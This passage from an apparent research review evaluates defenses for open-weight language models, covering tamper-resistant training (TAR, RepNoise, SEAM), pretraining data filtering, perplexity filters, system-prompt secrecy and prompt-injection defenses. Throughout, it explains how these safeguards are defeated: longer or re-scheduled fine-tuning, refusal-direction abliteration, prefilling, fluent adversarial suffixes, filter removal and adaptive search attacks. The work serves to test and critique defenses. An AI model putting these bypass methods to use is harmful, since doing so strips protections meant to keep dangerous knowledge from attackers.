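x is harmless text, L is the usual prediction loss, and h_w(x) and h_0(x) are the activations of the current model and of the model before this stage. Differentiating through 64 training steps would take too much computation, so the program computes the gradient of L_TR at the attacked weights and applies it to the original ones.

The choice of L_TR matters a great deal. When Tamirisa and colleagues maximized the attacker's loss, the model learned to make that loss rise sharply in the first few steps, but the attacker then recovered. For dangerous knowledge, they chose a loss that rewards maximum uncertainty about the next token, and the defense lasted through the whole simulated attack.

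When Llama-3-8B-Instruct was protected with TAR, its accuracy on questions about hazardous biology averaged 35.2% across 26 fine-tuning attacks, compared with 25% for guessing. With four other unlearning methods, accuracy after the attacks was 61% or more. TAR also lowered accuracy on other subjects from 67.3% to 54.7%. A version of TAR for refusals was much less effective. After fine-tuning, jailbreaks succeeded 63.9% of the time, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary model.

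The attacker in this threat model has "unrestricted access" to the weights and limited compute, for example 500 steps of fine-tuning. But the tests cover only fine-tuning, and the paper sets jailbreaks aside. It also reports that TAR holds up unevenly against some learning rates not used in its training and against parameter-efficient fine-tuning methods such as LoRA, which train only a small set of added weights.

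Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, let the attacker train but try to make the training ruin the model. Let g_h be the gradient of the loss on harmful examples and g_b the gradient on harmless ones. SEAM minimizes

L_unlearn(w) + α · L_refuse(w) + β · cos(g_h, g_b)

L_unlearn is the negative of the loss on harmful answers, so minimizing it pushes the model away from them and lengthens the attack. L_refuse is the loss on refusals to the same prompts. The cosine is 1 when the two gradients point the same way and −1 when they are opposed. One step of harmful fine-tuning changes the loss on harmless text by approximately

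−η · (g_h · g_b)

If the gradients are opposed, each step towards harmful answers makes the model worse at other tasks. Strong attacks on a SEAM version of Llama-2-7B lowered its average score on four general benchmarks to below 30%, which is close to chance on some of them.

SEAM's attacker can choose the learning rate and optimizer, and can train either all the weights or a LoRA adapter. This threat model is broader than those in much earlier work, but every attack in the main tests still fine-tunes the model.

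### The same attacks, run again

Qi and colleagues attacked the released RepNoise and TAR models while staying within each defense's threat model. Their smallest change was to shuffle the training examples. The RepNoise code presented them in a fixed order, so each attack gave the same result every time. When Qi and colleagues shuffled the examples and ran each attack five times, the most successful run at each of the two higher learning rates left the RepNoise model about as harmful as an undefended one.

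A re-evaluation of TAR repeated three of the original attacks five times each. The TAR paper had reported that two of them failed completely and that the third restored accuracy to about 45%. In the new runs, each attack's best run restored accuracy to above 60%, close to the model's accuracy before unlearning.

The published figures for both defenses fell within the range of the new runs, so the original measurements were not wrong. But an attacker can throw away failed runs. If one run succeeds with probability p, at least one of n independent runs succeeds with probability

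1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A defense that stops two out of three runs will fail at least once in five runs 87% of the time. An average over many attacks can be misleading for the same reason, since a real attacker would use whichever attack worked best. The main result in the TAR paper was the mean of 28 attacks, by Qi and colleagues' count, and 20 of them trained on the same biology dataset with different settings.

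Attacks also succeeded more consistently when Qi and colleagues replaced each team's custom code with a standard fine-tuning program from Hugging Face, and RepNoise then did no better than no defense. The programs differed in small ways, such as which tokens counted towards the loss.

When Qi and colleagues attacked TAR, they saw huge gradients in the first few steps, followed by a jump in the loss, and suspected that these early updates were damaging the model. So they extended the warm-up from 30 steps to 100, raising the learning rate more gradually from near zero, and then let the rate decay. The loss then fell smoothly, and the attack reliably recovered most of the knowledge. Like SpecDef, TAR seems to rely partly on unstable training, but its instability is confined to the start and a common learning-rate schedule removes it.

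Qi and colleagues ran one test without tampering with the model. The first TAR model they examined scored about 25% on the biology questions in the standard format, which compares only the probabilities of the letters A to D. When they put the same questions in Llama's chat format and had GPT-4o or human readers extract the answers from the text, accuracy rose above 45%, so the model could already answer many of the questions before anyone attacked it. A second version of TAR fixed this problem but became oversensitive to harmless biology questions.

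They also fine-tuned both models on data with no harmful content. A hundred harmless examples restored much of the RepNoise model's tendency to answer harmful questions. Training the TAR model on text it was meant to retain restored most of the targeted biology knowledge. Training cannot restore information that is absent from both the model and the data, so neither defense had removed what it targeted.

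The version of the TAR paper that Qi and colleagues examined claimed resistance to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning. A later version, which cites their study, claims resistance to hundreds.

### Other learning rates and longer training

An attacker who can fine-tune a model can also pick the learning rate, which is a single number in the training script. In the SpecDef study, Rosati and colleagues re-tested ten earlier defenses at five rates and counted the steps until a model answered more than 60% of the biology questions correctly. The table gives the average step counts over three runs at four of the rates. Where the model did not exceed 60%, the brackets show its accuracy after 510 steps.

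| Model | 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ | 3 × 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended Llama-3.1-8B | 93 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| RepNoise | Not reached (47%) | 40 | 30 | 33 |
| TAR | Not reached (31%) | 126 | 66 | 66 |

TAR seemed nearly unbreakable only at the lowest rate. At the higher rates it still slowed the attacker by a factor of three to seven, which made it one of the stronger defenses in the comparison. But the attacker needed at most 126 steps, far fewer than the 500 in TAR's own tests.

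The 60% mark is an imperfect measure of recovered knowledge. The undefended model began at 48% and passed 60% after as few as ten steps, so some of the improvement may come from adapting to the questions. The comparison is also a little unfair to RepNoise, which was designed for harmful requests in general, not for biology.

SEAM was not among the ten, but *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* includes a fine-tuning test of it. After fine-tuning on 1,000 examples, a tenth of them harmful, a version of Llama-3.1-8B defended with SEAM gave harmful answers to 73.4% of prompts, only slightly below the undefended model's 76.6%. Wang and colleagues had tried similar mixtures on Llama-2-7B, with up to a fifth of the data harmful, and the harmfulness score stayed below 10%. Differences in the models and in the data used to build the defense may explain part of the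 gap, but a developer could not safely assume that SEAM's published results would hold for another model.

Attackers can also train for longer. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, surveyed fifteen defenses, including RepNoise, TAR and SEAM, and found that each was designed against a limited attack, such as a bounded change to the weights or a short simulated training run. Nothing enforces that limit after release. They quote Carlini and colleagues' remark that there are few reasonable threat models in which an attacker can run 100 iterations but not 1,000.

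They tested six of the fifteen defenses, though not RepNoise, TAR or SEAM, on four open-weight models at three learning rates. Each of the 72 runs used the same 9,000 harmful examples and lasted up to 3,375 steps. They scored each answer from 0 to 1 by how useful it would be to someone making the harmful request. All 72 models were more harmful at the end than at release, by 0.372 on average. On Llama-3.1-8B at the highest learning rate, the six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended one finished at 0.528.

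"More harmful than at release" is a low bar, and the smallest increase was 0.022. The defense VAA kept Zephyr-7B below 0.07 throughout, but the defended model was much less capable from the outset, scoring 42.5% on general benchmarks against 66.4% for the undefended version. Zloczower and colleagues ran each attack with only one random seed, which matters given how much the results for RepNoise and TAR varied by seed. But more seeds would give the attacker more chances, so they are unlikely to make the defenses look stronger.

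### Attacks that need no training

Defenses against fine-tuning make sense if an attacker has to teach the model a harmful capability. Often the model already has that capability, and the attacker only has to stop it from refusing. The *Simple Attacks* study tried two ways to do this, abliteration and prefilling, on versions of SEAM and TAR.

The researchers estimated a refusal direction at each of the model's 32 layers from 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts. They then edited one layer at a time, at three strengths, producing 96 edited models. A prompt counted as a success if any of the 96 gave a harmful answer. The table shows the attack success rates for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on BeaverTails, a set of harmful questions. The last two columns give the rates when the attacker uses only one edit, chosen either for its results on other prompts or at random.

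| Model | No attack | Prefilling | Abliteration, best of 96 | One selected edit | One random edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 13% | 20% | 85% | Not given | Not given |
| SEAM | 2% | 6% | 73% | 58% | 4% |
| TAR | 5% | 9% | 26% | 6% | 5% |

An attacker can defeat SEAM by testing the edits on some spare prompts and keeping the best one, which then gets harmful answers to more than half of new prompts. On HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, one selected edit got harmful answers to only 8% of requests, but five selected edits reached 90%, so the attacker may need several edited copies of the model.

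The evidence against TAR is weaker. The increase from 5% to 26% comes from comparing one answer with the best of 96, and the attack hardly works with a single edit. An offline attacker can easily generate 96 answers but must then recognize the correct one, which is difficult for someone who is asking because they lack the expertise.

TAR did worse in other results from the same study. Abliteration succeeded against it on 83% of BeaverTails prompts when a different program judged the answers. On a small Gemma model, the rate under the original judge was 76%. The study also reports conflicting HarmBench figures, 33% in one place and 77% in another, for what should be the same attack. TAR's resistance to abliteration is therefore uncertain, and some of it may come from general damage to the model, since this version of TAR scored 47.4% on a broad knowledge test, 20 points below the undefended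 model.

The researchers also built these versions of TAR and SEAM themselves. They trained their TAR against simulated attacks of 4 to 16 steps instead of 64, and used it to protect refusals, the task on which TAR did poorly in its own paper. The results do not show how abliteration would affect the released TAR models, which had unlearned biology.

Prefilling did little against the 8-billion-parameter models, but the study used one fixed opening phrase with no attempt to improve it. Prefilling worked better on some smaller models, raising the success rate from 1% to 34% for a SEAM version of a small Qwen model.

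The study's proposed remedy, ART, simulates abliteration during training, much as TAR simulates fine-tuning. On its own, ART cut the success rate of abliteration from 99% to 65% and had no effect on fine-tuning. Combined with TAR, it lowered the success rates to 67% for abliteration and 43% for fine-tuning. This was the best combination against fine-tuning and close to the best against abliteration, but both rates are still far too high for a model with dangerous knowledge.

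*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports similar failures without any change to the weights. It tests two attacks on a small Llama model with a self-destructive safeguard, SafeLM (whose developers built safety into its pretraining), and Qwen3.5-9B. One attack combines a malicious system prompt with prefilling, and the other removes the refusal direction from the activations while the model runs. Harmful responses increased substantially, so the problem also affects safety measures built into pretraining.

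### Leaving the knowledge out

If a model does not know something, an attacker cannot uncover it by removing refusals. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried to keep models from learning about biological threats by removing related material from the data before training. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on the filtered text.

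The filter begins with a list of suspicious terms, which another language model extracted from specialist papers. Documents containing at least two of these terms go to a small classifier, which keeps or discards each one. The strictest version skips the classifier and discards every flagged document, about 8% of the pretraining collection. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed for training, and the team saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

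O'Brien and colleagues report that the filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, more than ten times as much as safeguards added after training. In a re-test by Rosati and colleagues, however, the strictly filtered model's score on the biology questions passed 60% after about 126 steps at a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵. At 10⁻⁵, the score rose only from 41% to 48% in 510 steps.

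The two results may not contradict each other. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training their models once the unfiltered one reached about 50% on this benchmark. A filtered model that scores 60% therefore outscores the unfiltered model, so the fine-tuning must have taught it new facts or made it better at this kind of test. O'Brien and colleagues were concerned about test-taking shortcuts and prepared versions of the benchmark that make them harder to use. The gap that remained on held-out questions in the rescaling experiments also suggests that some ignorance persists.

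The re-test shows that whether a filtered model resists fine-tuning for 10,000 steps depends on the learning rate, the training material and the questions. But an attacker still has to supply the knowledge a filtered model lacks, whereas a hundred harmless examples may be enough to undo RepNoise.

An attacker who already has the right documents can also put them in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models can use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, for instance by a search tool. Circuit breakers helped against this attack, but none of the defenses they tested withstood an attacker who combined it with fine-tuning. Filtering also does little to prevent harms that require no rare knowledge, such as harassment.

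### Does a damaged model count as a successful attack?

SEAM's main claim depends on the assumption that the attacker wants a model that is both compliant and capable. Wang and colleagues consider a model compromised only if its harmfulness score exceeds 10% and its average on general benchmarks is still above 30%. Zloczower and colleagues make the same assumption about the attacker. In the SpecDef study, a collapsed model counts as a success for the defender.

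Some condition of this kind makes sense because harmful-sounding text is easy to produce. The RepNoise team included a network with random weights as a control. After fine-tuning on 10,000 harmful examples, it scored as high as 0.86 for harmfulness, above the undefended Llama model's 0.74, by imitating the examples. It had no knowledge that could help anyone build a weapon. Wang and colleagues similarly found that when a SEAM model scored high for harmfulness after a strong attack, its answers contained no useful information.

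However, the condition conflicts with Rando and colleagues' point that attackers can accept a loss of general abilities. Someone who wants instructions for a weapon does not care whether the model can still pass a common-sense test. *Simple Attacks* also points out that the attacker can send only the harmful questions to the damaged model and use an untouched copy for everything else.

A usefulness condition, like the limit on pixel changes in image research, is legitimate only if it reflects what the attacker wants. A criminal seeking particular information cares about the quality of the harmful answers, which a general benchmark captures only indirectly. The choice of measure can therefore change whether a defense appears to work. CTRAP, another self-destructive defense, is supposed to make harmful fine-tuning destroy general ability. In the longest attack on Zephyr at the highest learning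 rate, general accuracy fell only from 57% to 50%, while the usefulness of the harmful answers rose from 0.028 to 0.521.

General ability matters more to an attacker who needs help with a long project that draws on many ordinary skills, such as finding and exploiting software flaws. A threat model should specify which of these attackers it covers, and a fixed threshold such as 30% is a crude substitute. SEAM fails its own criterion in one of the paper's tests. After a mild attack with types of harmful question not used in building the defense, the harmfulness score was 11.7% and the general score was 49.7%. SEAM still reduced the harm, since the undefended model's harmfulness score was 27.1%.

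The condition does not help SEAM against abliteration, because SEAM's self-destruction happens only when an attacker follows the harmful gradient, and abliteration does not follow one. A single selected edit lowered the SEAM model's score on the broad knowledge test only from 63.0% to 61.5%, leaving the attacker with a model that is both compliant and capable.

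## What can filters and system prompts protect once the weights are public?

Wrapper defenses such as filters and system prompts sit outside the weights, unlike RepNoise, TAR and SEAM, so someone who downloads a model gets no wrapper unless they install one. Wrappers can still protect a hosted service, or a company that runs an open-weight model for its own customers, but they can't stop people from misusing their own copies.

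### Why the wrapper doesn't bind a downloader

Researchers often test wrapper defenses on downloadable models because the weights let them use gradients to search for adversarial prompts. This is a sensible stress test for a hosted service. The threat model becomes inconsistent if the paper describes an attacker who holds the weights but must go through the wrapper, since that person could run the model without it.

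An attacker who has the weights can delete the code that applies a filter or system prompt. Even if that code stopped every attack that went through it, the bare model would be as vulnerable as before. Only tests of the bare model show how well it resists this attacker.

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that anyone with access to the model can trivially disable filters. They omit output filters from their list of safeguards with distinct implications for open-weight models, but still think releasing filters alongside the weights can be very valuable. OpenAI similarly warns in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that some companies will need to add safeguards to match the protection OpenAI builds into its hosted models. This advice is useful to an operator who wants the model to behave well.

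Tests of filters and system prompts can also support claims about a hosted service and its users. *GuardNet* (2025), a filter that screens prompts before they reach the model, assumes an attacker who can send unlimited queries and read the answers, but cannot modify the system prompt, the weights or the filter's code because the endpoint gives no access to them. Filters and system prompts can also protect an honest operator against prompt injection, since the attacker can't change the operator's copy.

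### A filter for unnatural text

The perplexity filter that Jain and colleagues tested in 2023 shows how much the result depends on who runs the model. They wanted to stop GCG, whose optimized suffixes usually look like gibberish. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model. The filter lets a prompt X through if

−(1/|X|) · Σ log p(x_i | x_0, …, x_(i−1)) < T

|X| is the number of tokens, p is the probability that the model gives each token after the ones before it, and T is a threshold. If every token has a probability of 1 in 10, the average is 2.3. If every token has a probability of 1 in 10,000, it is 9.2.

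A filter that averages over the whole prompt can miss a short strange string in a long ordinary one. Adding 20 strange tokens to 180 ordinary ones raises the average negative log-likelihood per token only to about 3.0. Jain and colleagues therefore also tested a windowed filter, which checks the prompt ten tokens at a time and flags it if any window exceeds the threshold.

The filter's thresholds are just high enough to let through every request in AdvBench, a set of plainly worded harmful requests. The filter therefore checks for the odd strings that an optimizer adds, not for harm, and relies on the model to refuse the harmful request.

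The attacker had a budget of 513,000 model evaluations, the same as in the original GCG work, which spread them over two models. The table shows how often the attack succeeded without a filter, how many attack strings passed the windowed filter, and how many ordinary instructions the filter flagged by mistake.

| Model | Attack success, no filter | Attack strings that passed | Ordinary prompts flagged |
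|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 79% | 0% | 14.8% |
| Falcon-7B-Instruct | 70% | 0% | 3.9% |
| Guanaco-7B | 96% | 0% | 16.2% |
| ChatGLM-6B | 4% | 0% | 2.5% |
| MPT-7B-Chat | 12% | 0% | 7.1% |

On average, the filter flagged about 9% of ordinary prompts. Jain and colleagues thought rejecting one in ten harmless queries would be untenable, and suggested passing flagged prompts to other defenses instead.

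They also tested an attacker who knows about the filter and adds perplexity to the objective of the search:

L = (1 − α) · L_target + α · L_ppl

L_target is low when the model begins the harmful answer, L_ppl is low when the string reads naturally, and α sets the balance between them. At α = 0.1, nearly every string passed the basic filter, but only about 20% passed the windowed one. At higher values of α, the attack stopped working. Shortening the string from 20 tokens to 10 helped the attacker. The 10-token strings jailbroke the model 52% of the time and passed the windowed filter 32% of the time, so at most 32% could have done both.

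Jain and colleagues concluded that the filter held up even in the white-box setting, "with currently available optimizers". This conclusion applies to an attacker who has to get past the filter. Somebody who runs Guanaco on their own computer can leave the filter out instead of running 513,000 evaluations to try to satisfy both terms of the objective. The relevant figure for that person is the 96% in the first column, which is a lower bound because they could also fine-tune the model.

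### Attacks that read like ordinary text

Even on a server, where users can't avoid it, the filter stops attacks only if they look strange. Jain and colleagues left open whether better text optimizers would appear. Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024) answered this in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* by adapting an attack called PRS, which inserts the harmful request into a prewritten template and improves a suffix by random search. Their version accepts a new token only if it strengthens the attack and the string still passes the filter.

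On 50 harmful requests to Llama-2-7B, the attack succeeded 90% of the time without a filter and 62% of the time against a windowed filter like that of Jain and colleagues. The filter raised the median computation about sevenfold, to 2.3 × 10¹⁷ operations. At 10¹⁴ operations per second, a graphics processor would need about 40 minutes instead of six. Jain and colleagues had argued that a defense has value if it dramatically increases the resources an attacker needs, but an extra half hour would deter few attackers. Boreiko and colleagues say such filters give a false sense of robustness, in line with the argument in *Obfuscated Gradients* that slowing an attack does not make a model more robust.

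However, Boreiko and colleagues used a more lenient filter, set to flag only 0.1% of ordinary prompts, whereas the 2023 filter flagged about 9%. They also built a filter that needs less compute, which measures how often each pair of neighboring tokens occurs in a large collection of text. When they tightened this filter until it flagged 5% of ordinary text, PRS could hardly exceed a 25% success rate on Llama-2-7B. Part of the difference between the studies may therefore come from the threshold. An operator can gain some protection by rejecting more harmless prompts, but those rejections would fall more heavily on speakers of some languages. Even at the lenient setting, the token-pair filter rejected 68.7% of test requests translated into Finnish, compared with 0.3% of the English originals.

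Boreiko and colleagues give their attacker white-box access but do not allow the attacker to omit the system prompt, prefill the answer or change the chat template. They assume that a provider supplies the template and a safe system prompt, and they grant access to the weights only to get a conservative estimate. The threat model is therefore coherent for a hosted service, but someone who downloads Llama-2-7B can write any system prompt or none.

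Human-written jailbreaks need no optimizer and pass perplexity filters easily. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) tested 100 such prompts, which rely on role-play, invented personas and similar framing, on six open-weight models. The perplexity detector never fired in 3,000 records across five thresholds, and 346 of those records were successful jailbreaks. Four of the six models refused all 100 prompts without any defense, so most of the safety in this experiment came from the models themselves.

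The five wrappers tested on single prompts hardly changed the average attack success rate, which was 13.3% with no defense and between 10.7% and 16.0% with one. The small differences are probably noise. For instance, the success rate against Gemma rose from 0% to 5% with the perplexity filter, although blocking prompts cannot cause a jailbreak.

Pratap and colleagues describe an attacker who can only send queries to a "locally deployed" model. This threat model is coherent if a company runs the model on its own server for employees or customers. But an attacker who owns the workstation also decides whether to install a wrapper.

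*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) similarly reports that a perplexity filter on retrieved emails worked extremely well against an attack that produces unreadable strings and poorly against one that produces readable text. An attacker who sends an email can't switch off a filter in Google's software, but can write fluent text that the filter often misses.

### Hiding a filter and putting it out of reach

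In 1883, the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Carlini and colleagues apply Kerckhoffs' principle even to attackers with only black-box access. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) concedes that hiding a design can make vulnerabilities harder to find, but warns that relying on secrecy is risky and creates a false sense of security.

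The principle is about what the attacker knows. An army that assumes the enemy has learned its cipher need not assume that the enemy can make it send messages unencrypted. Similarly, a provider should expect attackers to learn how its filter works, but may assume that they can't remove the filter if it runs on a server they don't control.

Schwinn and colleagues link the popularity of white-box testing to Kerckhoffs' principle. White-box tests measure whether a filter still works when the attacker knows its design and parameters, but they don't cover an attacker who can also delete the filter.

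*ChannelGuard* (2026) is a defense for systems in which several language model agents work together. It compares messages with a list of known attack phrases. Under its threat model, the attacker may know the list and reword an attack to avoid it, but can't turn the filter off because the defender controls the application code.

Secrecy can still affect how well a wrapper works. Jain and colleagues also had ChatGPT paraphrase each prompt before it reached the model, which lowered GCG's success rate on Vicuna from 79% to 5%. They then replaced ChatGPT with Llama-2-7B-chat, whose weights the attacker could use, and optimized a prompt that made this paraphraser copy a ten-token adversarial string unchanged. They reported only a single demonstration, without a success rate, but it shows that knowing the paraphraser's weights can be enough to defeat it while it is still running.

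Jain and colleagues defend secrecy on practical grounds, pointing out that Apple's Face ID and YouTube's Content ID get much of their security from secret model parameters. A provider can keep a filter's parameters secret on its own server and retrain the filter if they leak, but a developer who publishes the filter with the model can do neither.

In security engineering, a reference monitor is a check that attackers must not be able to bypass. A US government standard reproduced in CSF Tools' *AC-25* requires it to be "tamperproof, always invoked, and small enough to be subject to analysis and testing". A perplexity filter is small enough to analyze, and a provider can route every request through it. But an attacker who runs the model on their own computer can alter or skip the filter, so it fails the first two requirements there.

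Even when a model is hosted, users may be able to edit its system prompt or bypass its filters. Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, mention commercial applications that kept their prompts in JavaScript in the user's browser, where a user could edit them with ordinary developer tools. They note that users could bypass an output filter in the same way if the application stored responses there.

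### Nine ways to guard a secret

Deep and colleagues tested a setting in which the attacker cannot directly access the filters or system prompt around the model. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a system prompt containing three secrets, such as an access token, and had a second copy of Gemini try to extract them. In each of up to 500 rounds, the attacking copy wrote ten prompts, read the replies, and rewrote the most successful prompts for the next round. The researchers switched off Gemini's built-in safety filters to isolate the effect of the defenses they were testing.

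A scoring program searched each reply for text from the system prompt. Each secret was worth 0.30, the chatbot persona's name 0.10, and each passage of at least seven consecutive words 0.05. The table shows when each of the nine configurations first reached 0.9, the score for all three secrets.

| Configuration | First round with a score of 0.9 or more |
|---|---|
| No defense | 9 or earlier |
| Screening of user input by a pattern list and a second model | 39 |
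| Security rules in the system prompt | 49 |
| Tags that mark user input as data | 84 |
| Instruction to rank the system prompt above user input | 247 |
| Security rules at the start and end of the prompt | 277 |
| All of these defenses together | Never |
| Output filter alone | Never |
| All defenses and the output filter | Never |

The output filter is application code that blocks any reply containing a piece of the system prompt. There were no leaks in 15,000 attacks with this filter, and none with all defenses combined. (The paper gives 15,000 as the combined total for both configurations, but its six runs of 5,000 attacks add up to 30,000.) Deep and colleagues conclude that every defense that relied on the model to protect itself eventually broke, and that application code has to enforce security boundaries.

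The results for the combined defenses without an output filter complicate this conclusion. This configuration relied heavily on the model obeying its instructions, yet the scoring program never found a complete secret in 5,000 attacks. Of those attacks, 23 leaked something, but the highest score was 0.10, less than the value of one secret. This was only one run, and a longer one might have ended differently.

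The attacker in this study could send prompts and read what the application returned, but could not see the model's unfiltered reply, edit the application or switch off the check. The threat model is coherent because the check runs in separate application code, which enforces these limits. The attacker could also adapt to the defense for 500 rounds, which makes the test more demanding than one with a fixed list of attacks.

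The zero is still weaker evidence than it looks, because the filter and the scoring program search for nearly the same thing. The filter blocks any reply that contains a secret word for word. A reply that encodes or rewords the secret can pass the filter, but the scoring program doesn't count it as a leak. Deep and colleagues acknowledge that both programs miss such replies. The automated attacker also used this score to choose which prompts to keep, so it would have tended to discard a prompt that produced an encoded secret. The experiment shows that the filter stopped verbatim copies, which its code nearly guarantees, but not that the secrets were safe.

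Some attacks may not need the secret to appear in a reply. Deep and colleagues saw attackers extract information by observing how the model's refusals changed with the input, which a filter that searches for fixed strings can't prevent. They advise keeping credentials out of prompts and having a separate backend service perform sensitive operations, which is safer because the model can't reveal a credential it never receives. Their recommendation of commercial testing tools deserves more caution, since most of the team works for Swept AI, which sells those tools.

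It is also uncertain how well the result applies to other models, because the researchers tested the output filter only with Gemini. Without an added defense, GPT-5.4 revealed all three secrets after 10 rounds, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so after 300. A string search works the same way on any model's reply, but models may differ in how readily they encode or paraphrase a secret on request.

Harmful content is much harder to filter than a short list of secrets, such as access codes, because nobody can list every text that would help someone build a weapon. A filter for harmful answers therefore has to judge meaning, usually with another model, which attackers can also try to mislead.

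If a company ran the same application on an open-weight model, its output filter would still protect the secrets in its system prompt, because they aren't in the published weights and customers can't edit the company's code. Attackers could develop prompts unnoticed on their own copy of the model, but they would still have to send those prompts through the company's application to get the secrets. The filter wouldn't stop someone who wants harmful instructions from the model, because they can ask their own copy.

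## How much does a mismatched threat model inflate claimed robustness?

A robustness figure can be wrong because researchers tested the defense against an attacker with too few capabilities, or because they gave the attacker the right capabilities but did not search hard enough for attacks. The two errors need different remedies, and published results often mix them.

### Two errors in one number

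Let S be a capability bundle, and let R(S) again be the success rate of the best attack that S allows. The robustness of a defense under S is

Rob(S) = 1 − R(S)

If a bundle T contains every capability in S and at least one more, then R(T) ≥ R(S), so Rob(T) ≤ Rob(S). Extra capabilities therefore can't raise robustness.

Now let S_test be the bundle that researchers tested and S_real the bundle that actual attackers will have. The inflation due to the mismatch is

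inflation = Rob(S_test) − Rob(S_real)

If real attackers can do everything the tested attacker could, inflation is zero or positive. It can be negative if the researchers gave the tested attacker something real attackers lack.

The second error occurs within the tested bundle. Researchers know only r(S_test), the success rate of the best attack they found, so the robustness they report is 1 − r(S_test). The total overstatement is

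(1 − r(S_test)) − Rob(S_real) = [R(S_test) − r(S_test)] + [Rob(S_test) − Rob(S_real)]

The first bracket is the search gap and the second is the inflation. More searching shrinks only the search gap. Later researchers can put a lower bound on the total, since any successful attack within the real bundle shows that R(S_real) is at least that high. But they can't determine exactly how much of the total is inflation, because R(S_test) remains unknown.

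### The right attacker and a weak search

The best evidence on the search gap comes from Nasr and colleagues, who attacked 12 published defenses. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses.

Their three access settings are full white-box access, black-box access with the model's output probabilities, and black-box access with generated text only. The attacks belong to four families, all of which repeatedly propose inputs, score the defended system's responses, and use the best inputs to produce the next batch.

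- Gradient attacks use the model's gradients to choose tokens. Nasr and colleagues tried this family on only one defense because they consider current versions unreliable.
- Reinforcement learning trains a separate language model to write attacks. It gets five tries per session and 32 sessions per target, and its weights shift towards whatever scored well.
- Evolutionary search asks a language model to rewrite the most promising attempts, with comments from a second model that acts as a critic.
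- Human red-teaming took the form of a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

Three of the defenses work through the prompt. Spotlighting uses special markers to separate trusted text from the rest, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. On AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks for tool-using agents, the benchmark's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and 4% against Prompt Sandwiching. The evolutionary search succeeded at least 95% of the time against both defenses on three of the four models tested. RPO is a system prompt automatically optimized to resist jailbreaks. Reinforcement learning attacks succeeded against it in 98% of cases, and gradient-based attacks in 96%.

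Defenses trained into the weights did no better. The attack success rate against Meta-SecAlign rose from a reported 2% to 96%, and reinforcement learning attacks succeeded every time against circuit breakers and against StruQ, which trains a model to keep instructions apart from data. Data Sentinel, which checks whether an input stops a model from repeating a secret key, also failed, because the attacker could redirect the model to a different task, which it performed with over 80% accuracy.

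The table shows AgentDojo results for two of the models. "Fixed" is the benchmark's standard attack text, and "search" is the evolutionary search with up to 800 queries per scenario.

| Defense | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
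| Protect AI detector | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard detector | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| PromptGuard detector | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor detector | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The fixed attack never succeeded on GPT-5 Mini, even with no defense, so it could not have shown whether any defense helped. The search results for that model are more mixed than a reader would expect from the headline figure. Spotlighting seems to have reduced the search's success rate from 75% to 47%, although Nasr and colleagues note that their search varies a lot between runs. PIGuard was the most resistant detector on Gemini, but it cut the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 74% to 39%.

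People were still better attackers than the programs. In 29 scenarios that both attempted, at least one participant succeeded in every one, while the search succeeded in 69%. The comparison favors the humans because many of them attempted each scenario and the search ran only once.

All of these attacks change only the defended model's input. White-box attackers had access to gradients with respect to the parameters, but none used them to update a defended model's weights. The reinforcement learning attack does update weights, but only those of the attacker's own model. The results therefore show how badly earlier papers underestimated attacks on inputs, but they don't measure the effect of tampering with weights.

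For circuit breakers, the mismatched threat model adds no inflation on the benchmark used in the new tests. Zou and colleagues' claim covered attackers they did not test, but prompts alone succeeded 100% of the time in the new tests, so R(S_test) is already at its maximum and tampering could not raise it. The whole overstatement on that benchmark therefore comes from the search gap.

### Where searching ends and a new capability begins

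The two errors are harder to separate when a stronger search also requires more access. Nasr and colleagues attacked the four detectors with a search that used each detector's confidence score. Anyone can download three of them and compute the score, so an attacker already has access to it. The fourth, Model Armor, is a proprietary Google product, so an attacker would need some way to obtain its score.

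Testing a defense only against attackers who do not know how it works can also inflate its claimed robustness. MELON runs an agent a second time with a harmless substitute for the user's request, and flags any tool call that appears in both runs. An attacker who did not know this succeeded 76% of the time on a Llama model, and one who had read the paper reached 95%. The second figure is the relevant one under Kerckhoffs' principle, that a system should be secure even if attackers know how it works.

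A threat model also includes the attacker's query budget. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) reports that Gemini 4 Argon, the most robust model in its tests, resisted 87% of attacks when the attacker could make 150 queries but only 66% at the full budget. The higher figure is correct if the provider enforces a 150-query limit. Without such a limit, stopping the test at 150 queries would have overstated robustness by at least 21 points. The paper also finds that more capable models make stronger attackers, so a robustness figure can become outdated even if the defense hasn't changed.

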